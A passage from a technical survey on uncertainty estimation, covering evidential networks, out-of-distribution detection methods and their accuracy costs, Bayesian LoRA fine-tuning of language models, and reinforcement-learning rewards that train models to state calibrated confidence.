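The simplest evidential loss is log S − log α_y, where y is the correct class. This is the NLL with a new formula for the probabilities, so the theory of proper scoring rules gives no reason to expect worse predictions. Another version uses squared errors. Training normally adds a regulariser that penalises evidence for the wrong classes. It removes the evidence for the correct class, then measures how far the remaining Dirichlet is from a flat one.

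### Examples that stop teaching the network

Evidential networks often predict much worse than ordinary ones on harder datasets. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, traced this to the step that turns logits into evidence. With the NLL version of the loss, the gradient with respect to logit oₖ is

(1/S − yₖ/αₖ) · deₖ/doₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Under ReLU, the last factor is zero for every negative logit. If all the logits for a training image are negative, the network outputs no evidence and learns nothing from the image, even though the label is right there.

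Softplus and exp never reach exactly zero, but they get close. With 100 classes and every logit at −5, the gradient on the correct logit is about −0.0066 for both functions. An ordinary softmax network with the same logits has a gradient of −0.99, 150 times as large.

Pandey and Yu recommend exp, partly because they prove that its gradients are larger than those of softplus at negative logits. But the ratio between the two gradients is 1 + exp(o), where o is the logit, so it is never more than 2 at negative logits and is almost exactly 1 at −5. The difference is bigger when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose one wrong class out of 100 has evidence of 900 and the others have none, so S is 1,000. The gradient that pushes this logit down is 0.9 with exp but only 0.001 with ReLU or softplus, so training with either of those can barely correct the mistake.

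Pandey and Yu trained a small network with ReLU evidence on four handwritten digits. The network soon produced zero evidence for two of them, and training accuracy stayed at 50%. An ordinary softmax network quickly learned all four.

The regulariser can make this worse, because lowering the evidence for wrong classes moves images towards the region where gradients vanish. Pandey and Yu used a regulariser weight of 1 on CIFAR-100 and counted the training images whose evidence averaged 0.01 or less per class. The count was all 50,000 with ReLU, 48,318 with exp and 29,483 with softplus, so exp offers little protection against a strong regulariser.

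### Accuracy with better losses

Pandey and Yu's own method, RED, keeps exp and adds the term −u · log e_y to the loss, treating u as a constant. The term's gradient on the correct logit is −u, which is −1 when there is no evidence, about the same as for a softmax network, and approaches zero as evidence accumulates. They tested RED with a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets. The last column of the table shows how well u separated CIFAR-100 images from pictures of house numbers.

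| Evidence function | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-100, NLL | CIFAR-100, squared error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 41.4% | 61.3% | 31.5% | 0.743 |
| Softplus | 95.2% | 74.5% | 15.7% | 0.806 |
| Exp | 95.1% | 76.1% | 43.0% | 0.880 |
| RED | 95.2% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 0.883 |

Pandey and Yu report that an evidential network reached 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 points below an ordinary softmax network, which therefore scored roughly 75%. An evidential loss can thus sharply reduce accuracy, but the size of the drop depends on the activation function and the form of the loss. With the exp activation and the NLL loss, accuracy did not visibly drop, and RED added only 0.3 points. With squared error, RED added 33 points. The ReLU result on CIFAR-10 had a spread of almost 20 points, so some runs evidently failed while others did much better.

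The exp version does well largely because it is close to an ordinary network. Its probabilities are (exp(oₖ) + 1)/Σⱼ(exp(oⱼ) + 1), which approach the usual softmax as the evidence grows. The two also detect unfamiliar images about equally well. The ordinary network's largest softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 0.867, 0.016 below RED's.

The choice of regulariser weight still involves some trade-off between accuracy and informative uncertainty. Without the regulariser, the network had low uncertainty on nearly all test images. Increasing the weight made the uncertainty more informative, but increasing it too far lowered accuracy. For the NLL results above, Pandey and Yu used a weight of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100. RED made accuracy much less sensitive to the weight, which may be more useful than its small gain at the best setting.

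*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extended the repair to a wider family of evidence functions and applied it to more tasks, including restoring damaged photographs of faces. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting the Dirichlet after training the network, as Shen, Bu and colleagues did with their meta-model.

### Whether the evidence measures knowledge

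Bengs and colleagues (2022) and Jürgens and colleagues (2024) objected that an accurate evidential network could still give misleading uncertainty estimates. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, summarises the criticism as showing that these methods cannot behave in some of the ways people expect and are therefore unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

If every label for some kind of image is class 1, the evidential training loss log S − log α₁ keeps falling as e₁ grows, whether there are three such images or 3,000. The evidence is therefore not tied to the amount of data, although the word suggests a count of observations. In a Bayesian model of counts, evidence would be such a count, so starting from α = (1, 1, 1), 12 examples of the first class would give (13, 1, 1) and 120 would give (121, 1, 1).

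When the labels are mixed, the NLL version depends only on the ratios αₖ/S, so the parameters (13, 1, 1) and (26, 2, 2) have the same loss, although their uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.1. The regulariser gives the first a lower penalty because it contains no evidence for the wrong classes. This holds for any number of training examples, so the reported uncertainty reflects the penalty rather than the amount of training data.

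There is a further oddity when the regulariser does its job perfectly. If all the evidence belongs to one class, the probability p of that class satisfies

1 − p = u · (K − 1)/K

For the evidence (12, 0, 0), both sides are 0.13. Ranking inputs by u is then the same as ranking them by the largest probability, which any classifier already provides.

Pandey and colleagues reply that high uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data is intended to prevent overconfident mistakes. They treat the critics' work as a separate question about how to interpret the uncertainty. Their reply reasonably defends evidential learning as a cautious detector, which only needs to rank inputs well by uncertainty. It doesn't answer the objection that u fails to measure the uncertainty that more data could resolve. The ranking can also be poor, as evidential learning came near the bottom when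 Wizgall and colleagues compared methods against known epistemic uncertainty.

Hoarau proposes a test that could in principle apply to any method that outputs a distribution over probabilities. The test takes all inputs for which a two-class model outputs the same distribution, and compares probabilities drawn from that distribution with how often the first class occurs. The average squared difference should equal the distribution's variance.

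This test checks only whether a model's mean probability is right for each group, because the average squared difference always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean. A model that passes would still pass if every α were multiplied by ten, which shrinks the variance but leaves the means unchanged. Hoarau tested ensembles, dropout and several other methods but no evidential networks, and a pass by an evidential network would not have settled the dispute.

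### Outlier exposure and logit normalisation

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2019. It keeps the softmax and adds a second set of images, the outliers, which belong to none of the classes. The loss becomes

NLL on the training images + γ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ]

The added term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, it is 1.10 for that uniform prediction and 3.08 for a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The constant γ sets the weight of the outliers in the loss.

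Accuracy could suffer if some outliers look like training images, but a simple calculation suggests that calibration is at greater risk. Suppose that for some kind of image the true class probabilities are q, and that the ordinary loss has total weight a there and the outlier term has total weight b. The best prediction is then

pₖ = (a · qₖ + b/K)/(a + b)

If a = b and q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this gives about (0.47, 0.32, 0.22). The network becomes underconfident on real members of the first class but still gives that class the highest probability. A sufficiently flexible network would lose no accuracy, but a real one might, because it has to use some of its capacity on the outliers.

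The method also depends on having suitable outliers. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that outlier exposure was almost perfect on the usual small benchmarks with CIFAR-10 but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute much of the success on small benchmarks to the training outliers having features similar to those of the test outliers. For a dataset as varied as ImageNet, it is hard to find training outliers that cover everything the network might encounter.

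Logit normalisation, proposed by Wei and colleagues in 2022, needs no outliers. Once an ordinary network classifies a training image correctly, it can keep lowering the NLL simply by making all its logits larger. Doubling the logits (3, 1, 0) to (6, 2, 0), for example, raises the largest probability from 0.84 to 0.98. Logit normalisation removes this option by dividing the logits by their overall length during training:

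pₖ = exp(zₖ/(τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/(τ‖z‖))

The constant τ is a temperature. Both lists of logits now give the same probabilities, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the proportions between logits. As with temperature scaling, the division cannot change the predicted class, so it can affect accuracy only by leading training to different weights.

### Accuracy and detection on the same benchmarks

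Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods on shared datasets. For each method, they trained a ResNet-18 three times on the CIFAR datasets and used a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Near-OOD images resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far-OOD images, such as digits or textures, are usually easier to detect. The benchmark kept the classes of the training outliers separate from those of the test outliers. An earlier version let them overlap, which made detection close to ordinary classification.

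The first three methods below are post-hoc and use the same plain network, so they share its accuracy. KNN uses distances to training examples, and ASH removes most of the features before scoring. The other methods change the training. RotPred also trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated, MOS sorts the classes into groups, and CSI trains the network to match altered copies of an image. UDG, like outlier exposure, trains on extra outlier images.

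| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, near / far | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, near / far | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.06% | 0.880 / 0.907 | 77.25% | 0.803 / 0.778 | 76.18% | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| KNN | 95.06% | 0.906 / 0.930 | 77.25% | 0.802 / 0.824 | 76.18% | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 95.06% | 0.753 / 0.785 | 77.25% | 0.782 / 0.806 | 76.18% | 0.782 / 0.957 |
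| RotPred | 95.35% | 0.927 / 0.966 | 76.03% | 0.764 / 0.884 | 76.55% | 0.765 / 0.900 |
| Logit normalisation | 94.30% | 0.923 / 0.967 | 76.34% | 0.785 / 0.815 | 76.45% | 0.746 / 0.915 |
| MOS | 94.83% | 0.715 / 0.764 | 76.98% | 0.804 / 0.802 | 72.81% | 0.729 / 0.828 |
| CSI | 91.16% | 0.895 / 0.920 | 61.60% | 0.715 / 0.663 | – | – |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63% | 0.948 / 0.960 | 76.84% | 0.883 / 0.814 | – | – |
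| UDG | 92.36% | 0.899 / 0.941 | 71.54% | 0.780 / 0.796 | – | – |

These results give some support to the claim that building in uncertainty estimation lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy on the CIFAR datasets for 12 methods that modify training. Eleven were less accurate than the plain network on CIFAR-10, and all 12 were less accurate on CIFAR-100. The comparisons share one baseline, so they are not independent, but that baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points.

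Most of the drops in accuracy are small. Logit normalisation lost 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.3 or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Outlier exposure lost 0.4 points on each, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.42, so three runs are too few to tell whether the drop is real. RotPred's gain on CIFAR-10 is also within the variation between runs, but its drop of 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 exceeds that variation. Zhang and colleagues wrote that most methods lost less than one point, which is true across the whole benchmark, but on CIFAR-100 seven of the 12 lost more.

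Methods that lost a lot of accuracy did not detect OOD images especially well. CSI lost almost 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, and its AUROC was below that of MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The loss seems more likely to come from a poor match between the method and the training setup than from a trade-off between accuracy and detection, because a trade-off should have given CSI better detection in return.

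On ImageNet, RotPred and logit normalisation were 0.4 and 0.3 points more accurate than the plain network. These gains are weak evidence because each method was run only once. Also, where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network for 30 epochs instead of starting from scratch. The extra training could account for a gain this small, and a brief fine-tune may not show how the method would affect accuracy over a full run.

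The best method for detecting OOD images depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, two methods that change training, RotPred and logit normalisation, beat every post-hoc method on both kinds of OOD image. On ImageNet, ASH, which leaves the classifier unchanged, beat every method that changes training. But methods that preserve accuracy can still detect OOD images poorly. The Mahalanobis score's near-OOD AUROC was 0.842 on CIFAR-10, 0.587 on CIFAR-100 and 0.554 on ImageNet, the last barely better than guessing.

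Outlier exposure depends on having suitable outliers, consistent with what Wang and colleagues describe. On CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from classes related in style to one of the near-OOD test sets. The method had the best near-OOD AUROC by a wide margin, but it was worse than KNN on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did not train with outliers on ImageNet, because they could not easily find images that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

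Some training changes that weren't designed for detection improved both accuracy and detection. The augmentation scheme AugMix raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% and the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 0.782 to 0.822, the best in the benchmark. This agrees with Krumpl and colleagues' result for AugMix. DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels, beat an ordinary supervised network of the same architecture on classification and on every OOD detection test.

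### Conflicts with other aims

Good OOD detection can interfere with recognizing familiar things under unfamiliar conditions. For example, a dog classifier should ideally still classify a blurred photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ImageNet classes to the images that a detector should accept. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10%. It fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for MSP, and from 0.729 to 0.662 for MOS, which had the smallest drop.

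This doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy when it has to answer everything. It does harm when the system declines to answer whatever the detector flags, because the system then discards correct answers on shifted images. Wang and colleagues describe the same tension between handling a shift and detecting it, and propose a measure that accounts for both, called outlier-aware accuracy.

Accuracy and outlier detection can improve together, however. AugMix raised accuracy on the mixture of ordinary and shifted images from 54.4% to 57.5%. It also raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares features with those of the training classes, from 0.612 to 0.697. Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation in general helps because varied training images make a network rely more on what an object is and less on incidental patterns. This may explain both gains, since such a network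 should classify blurred images more accurately and be less likely to mistake an unfamiliar object with a familiar texture for a known one.

Calibration on familiar images can conflict with OOD detection too. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) trained ordinary and variational Bayesian networks on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the source of OOD images. It added one loss term that penalised miscalibration on the training data and another that pushed predictions on outliers towards a uniform distribution, much as outlier exposure does.

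The calibration term cut ECE by more than 20% for the ordinary network and by half for the Bayesian one. It did not improve OOD detection, and increasing its weight gradually affected accuracy. The outlier term greatly improved detection, but accuracy on familiar images fell as detection improved. With both terms, the Bayesian network was better calibrated than with the outlier term alone, but less accurate at the same level of detection.

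These experiments may overstate the benefit of the outlier term, because the method assumes that training outliers come from the same distribution as the OOD inputs at test time. Even so, Huang could not get the best accuracy, ECE and OOD detection together when the model answered every input. Huang also trained a small network to reject images whose confidence was likely to be wrong. With this network, the combined method beat the version without the calibration term on all three measures, but only when it answered fewer than about half of the familiar images.

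## Language models fine-tuned to carry or state their uncertainty

Few developers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so most fine-tune a pretrained one on their own data. Fine-tuning can add uncertainty estimates in two ways. Bayesian fine-tuning learns a distribution over a small set of new weights. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately alongside its answer. Both methods change the training, so either could lower accuracy.

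### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8. At that rank, a W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training starts with BA = 0, so the model initially behaves identically to the original. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ so that predictions take no extra time.

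Low-rank adaptation makes Bayesian methods much less computationally demanding, because they need a posterior only for the adapter matrices A and B. In a model with 32 layers and two adapted weight matrices per layer, a mean-field Gaussian needs about 4.2 million variances instead of several billion. A full covariance matrix would still be too large to use. These methods also ignore any uncertainty about the frozen weights.

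LoRA's weight update is the product of two matrices, A and B, and this product is not Gaussian even when A and B both are. BLoB, a version of Bayes by Backprop for LoRA, avoids this problem by putting a distribution on A alone.

### Llama-2 on six sets of questions

In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions. They compared AdamW with several other methods, including IVON, the variational optimiser that Shen and colleagues had tested on GPT-2. Two of the others were SWA, which averages the weights that training passes through, and SWAG, which also fits a Gaussian to those weights. The table gives averages over the six sets.

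| Method | Passes per answer | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 76.1% | 0.218 | 2.24 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 | 76.3% | 0.202 | 2.01 |
| Laplace approximation (KFAC) | 1, plus gradients | 75.7% | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| SWA | 1 | 77.2% | 0.131 | 0.73 |
| SWAG | 10 | 77.2% | 0.081 | 0.60 |
| IVON, means only | 1 | 78.9% | 0.172 | 1.60 |
| IVON, averaged | 10 | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |

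IVON had the best accuracy, and the post-hoc Laplace approximation had the lowest ECE. Laplace lost 0.4 points of accuracy, which is small compared with the variation between runs. A diagonal version of Laplace, which ignores correlations between weights, did worse, with 74.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.153.

The AdamW baseline was extremely overconfident. On the smaller WinoGrande set, where each question has two options, it was right 66.5% of the time but had an NLL of 4.19. Always giving both options a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. If AdamW's right answers added nothing to the loss, its wrong ones typically gave the correct option a probability of about four in a million. Cong and colleagues measured every model at the end of training, after it had time to overfit, and did not include temperature scaling. Almost any smoothing would have improved calibration here. SWA, which does not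 estimate uncertainty, had a lower ECE with a single pass than IVON's means.

IVON's accuracy gain is harder to explain away, since IVON also beat SWA by 1.7 points. IVON took almost no extra time. Drawing the noise and updating the weights took 2.8 milliseconds per training step, compared with 316 milliseconds for the rest of the step. The overhead was much larger in the GPT-2 experiments, probably because IVON had to draw noise for every weight in the model.

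### Trading accuracy for calibration at test time

Averaging IVON's predictions over ten samples cut ECE from 0.172 to 0.106 but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Most of that loss came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.3%. On four of the six sets, accuracy changed by half a point or less.

A user can choose a point between these two results without retraining. If m stands for the means and v for the variances, the samples come from

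N(m, τv)

where τ = 0 gives the means alone and τ = 1 gives the full posterior. At τ = 0.25, the noise in each weight has half its usual standard deviation. As Cong and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 1, accuracy generally fell and NLL improved. They suggest that ten samples may be too few, in which case more samples would reduce the loss.

The user can also avoid the loss by taking the answer from the means and the confidence from the samples. Suppose the means give option A a probability of 0.9, but the samples give A an average of 0.45 and option B 0.55. The system then answers A with a confidence of 0.45, and a confidence below one half in a two-way choice is a useful warning. Accuracy stays at 78.9% because every answer still comes from the means. This takes 11 passes instead of 10. Cong and colleagues did not report how well calibrated the combination is, so a user would have to check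 that on validation data.

### Newer models and a stronger baseline

The follow-up, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2 with three billion parameters. It also set to zero the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest variances after IVON training. These are averages over the same six sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy, means only | ECE, means only | Accuracy, full method | ECE, full method |
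|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | – | – |
| Laplace approximation (KFAC) | – | – | 79.2% | 0.082 |
| BLoB | 80.1% | 0.109 | 78.4% | 0.054 |
| IVON, pruned | 80.8% | 0.133 | 80.7% | 0.101 |

Averaging over samples now lowered IVON's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so better calibration did not require the earlier drop in accuracy. IVON's lead over AdamW also shrank, from 2.8 points to 1.3. BLoB had the lowest ECE when it averaged over samples, but it was 1.1 points less accurate than AdamW.

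The follow-up did not include temperature scaling either. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) included it in tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its methods also included BLoB and a post-hoc method called TFB, but not IVON. TFB adds noise to a finished LoRA model and searches for the largest amount that keeps the loss of accuracy within a limit the user sets in advance. On OpenBookQA, one of the six sets above, all the methods had nearly the same accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling was competitive on every uncertainty measure.

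Samplawski and colleagues argue that these question sets are a poor test because modern models can already answer most of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On the smaller WinoGrande set, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 76.0%, but NLL also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61, so the fine-tuned model was severely overconfident. Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the methods gave similar results on larger versions of WinoGrande.

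Bayesian methods did better in active learning, where uncertainty estimates are used to choose which examples to label next. The model started with ten labelled examples, and the developer repeatedly labelled the ten more that looked most informative and retrained it. On a task of matching graphs to equations, every Bayesian method except Laplace had a better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning. ScalaBL did best, but some of the same researchers had developed it, so an independent replication would be useful. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for users who only want a calibrated classifier.

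In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a different posterior on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Training took about 1.2 times as much computation as ordinary LoRA. Accuracy stayed competitive, and ECE fell by 84% in the best case.

### A reward for accurate confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a model can express uncertainty by spreading its probability over a short list of options. Free-form answers have no such list, because the model can word the same answer in many ways and may reason for hundreds of tokens first. One solution is to have the model write its confidence as a number.

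Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence q:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

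p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so for any given answer the expected score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With matching confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

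The reward needs the correctness term because without it a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it zero confidence. If a model accurately states its probability p of being right, its expected reward from calibration alone is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right but 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues point out this weakness in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

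A logarithmic penalty has a similar problem even with the correctness term. Its expected reward under honest confidence is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If the reward adds a logarithmic score to correctness, an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0 at p = 0 and 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18 = −0.30 at p = 0.2, so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than one with a 20% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight helps at p = 0.2, but for any finite weight the problem remains at some smaller p, because the logarithm has no lower limit. The squared error never exceeds 1, so using it instead avoids the problem.

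### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics problems. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the HotpotQA training questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence for a confident answer.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. This post-hoc method was a strong baseline because the classifier was a second model with seven billion parameters. The AUROC columns show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

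| Training and test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness reward + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| | Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six new tasks | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness reward + classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
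| Mathematics, same kind of task | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness reward + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| | Calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five new tasks | Correctness reward | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Correctness reward + classifier | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | Calibration reward | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The calibration reward barely changed accuracy on tasks like those used in training. The 0.9-point loss on HotpotQA is within sampling error, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 test questions. On new tasks, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA and fell by 1.6 points after training on mathematics.

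The classifier was the better detector on familiar mathematics problems, but on new tasks the calibration reward gave better ECE and AUROC after both kinds of training. Damani and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that a single model can use the same internal features to answer a question and to judge the answer.

They also tried a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples before the reinforcement learning, to teach the model to analyze its uncertainty more specifically. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, equal to the classifier's, but accuracy on new tasks dropped to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. They suspect that the extra fine-tuning made the model forget other skills, so the reward itself may have contributed little to the drop.

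### Later experiments with larger losses

Two studies from 2026 tested the same reward on other models and often found that accuracy fell. Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026) trained three models on mathematics. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming. Each study also proposed a modified method, shown in the last column.

| Study and model | Test | Correctness reward | Calibration reward | Modified method |
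|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% |

The calibration reward reduced the score by either 0.9 or 3.9 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The correctness-only model scored 57.4% when Ma and colleagues asked it to state a confidence as well as an answer, and 60.4% when they asked only for an answer and used the model's token probabilities as its confidence.

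The effect on accuracy also depends on the task. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, while on the easier MATH-500 it rose from 88.0% to 90.2%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to about two of them. On tasks outside mathematics, Lee and Lee found that training with the calibration reward gave higher accuracy than training with the correctness reward for two of their three models, by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.7 for Llama-8B.

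The reward formula may partly explain the losses on hard problems. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The difference is 2q, whereas in ordinary training it is always 1. If the model correctly reports a 5% chance of success, being right is worth only 0.1 more than being wrong, so the reward does little to improve the model on the problems it usually fails. Giving correctness a weight of 2 would raise the difference to 1 + 2q, and reporting honest confidence would still maximize the expected reward. An experiment that varied this weight could test the explanation fairly easily.

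Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between the gradients for correctness and calibration. A model tends to be more confident in the sampled answers that are right, so making right answers more common raises its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, the calibration term works to lower that confidence. But their proof treats accuracy as fixed, while training raises it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.92 when it is right and 0.887 when it is wrong, or 0.90 overall. If its accuracy rises to 50% and those two averages stay the same, its overall confidence is still about 0.90, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40. The conflict is therefore less general than the proof suggests. In their own run, though, training only for correctness raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and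 overconfidence got worse.

### Removing the loss

Ma and colleagues propose giving each part of the output its own reward. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The calibration reward therefore can't directly change how the model solves problems.

With this separation, the model matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and had an average ECE of 0.128. Removing only the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. This is the best evidence in either study that the two rewards interfere during training, and that the interference comes from how developers combine them.

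The method has a flaw that should be easy to fix. Its calibration reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether this answer is right with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. If the two are weighted equally and the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right then does best by always stating 0.85. With squared error, it would do best by stating 0.70.

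In Lee and Lee's method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, they penalise any difference between this and its confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, they penalise confidence in the reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and a little over half for Llama-8B. However, it also rewards the model for understating its confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn the highest reward at a stated confidence of 0.40. Understatement may help on unfamiliar questions, where these models are usually too confident, but it means the stated confidence is no longer the model's best estimate of its chance of being right.

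Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, use the probabilities a model gives its own answers rather than a number it states. For a right and a wrong answer to the same question, they take the gap between the right answer's average log-probability per token and the wrong answer's. They show that training on correctness alone raises the average gap. This need not rank more right answers above wrong ones. For example, gaps of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.4 with all three pairs in the right order, while gaps of 3, −0.1 and −0.1 average 0.93 with two pairs in the wrong order.

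They replace this implicit objective with the loss log(1 + exp(−t/τ)), which falls little when an already large gap widens, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. The constant τ controls how sharply it does so. On the 2025 AIME problems, a seven-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for correctness-only training, with accuracy at least as high. This AUROC compares answers to the same question, so it shows whether the model can pick its best attempt, but not whether it can predict which questions it will fail.

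The method also filters out some training answers that look like lucky guesses or near misses. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or declined, so the new loss alone does not explain the good result. SimKO, an earlier attempt to fix overconfidence, lost about 12 points on one of Wang and colleagues' tests.

*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the difference between its predicted and actual success. Task performance and calibration both improved, including on a multi-turn personal assistant task.

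### What it costs to sample many answers

Users can estimate a model's uncertainty without changing its training by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two methods of this kind, Deg and EigV, performed best overall, though the ranking varied with the task.

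Deg computes uncertainty as one minus the average similarity between a model's answers. If four of five answers agree and the fifth differs from all of them, 17 of the 25 ordered pairs match (counting each answer with itself), so the average similarity is 0.68 and the uncertainty is 0.32. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights. But it measures only agreement, so a model that repeats the same mistake five times gets an uncertainty of zero.

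Generating the answers takes the most compute. Damani and colleagues counted the tokens their models wrote per HotpotQA question, which allows a rough comparison. The figure for ten answers is just the figure for one multiplied by ten.

| Source of the confidence | Tokens per question | Relative to one answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, one answer | 92 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Calibration reward, confidence only | 113 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
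| Calibration reward, with written analysis | 249 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Correctness reward, ten answers | 920 | 10 | – |

Deg also has to compare the answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and judging whether two answers mean the same thing usually takes a second, smaller model. Ou and colleagues list versions that need less computation and compare only the words. The post-hoc classifier requires no extra tokens, but the user has to run another large model on each question and answer.

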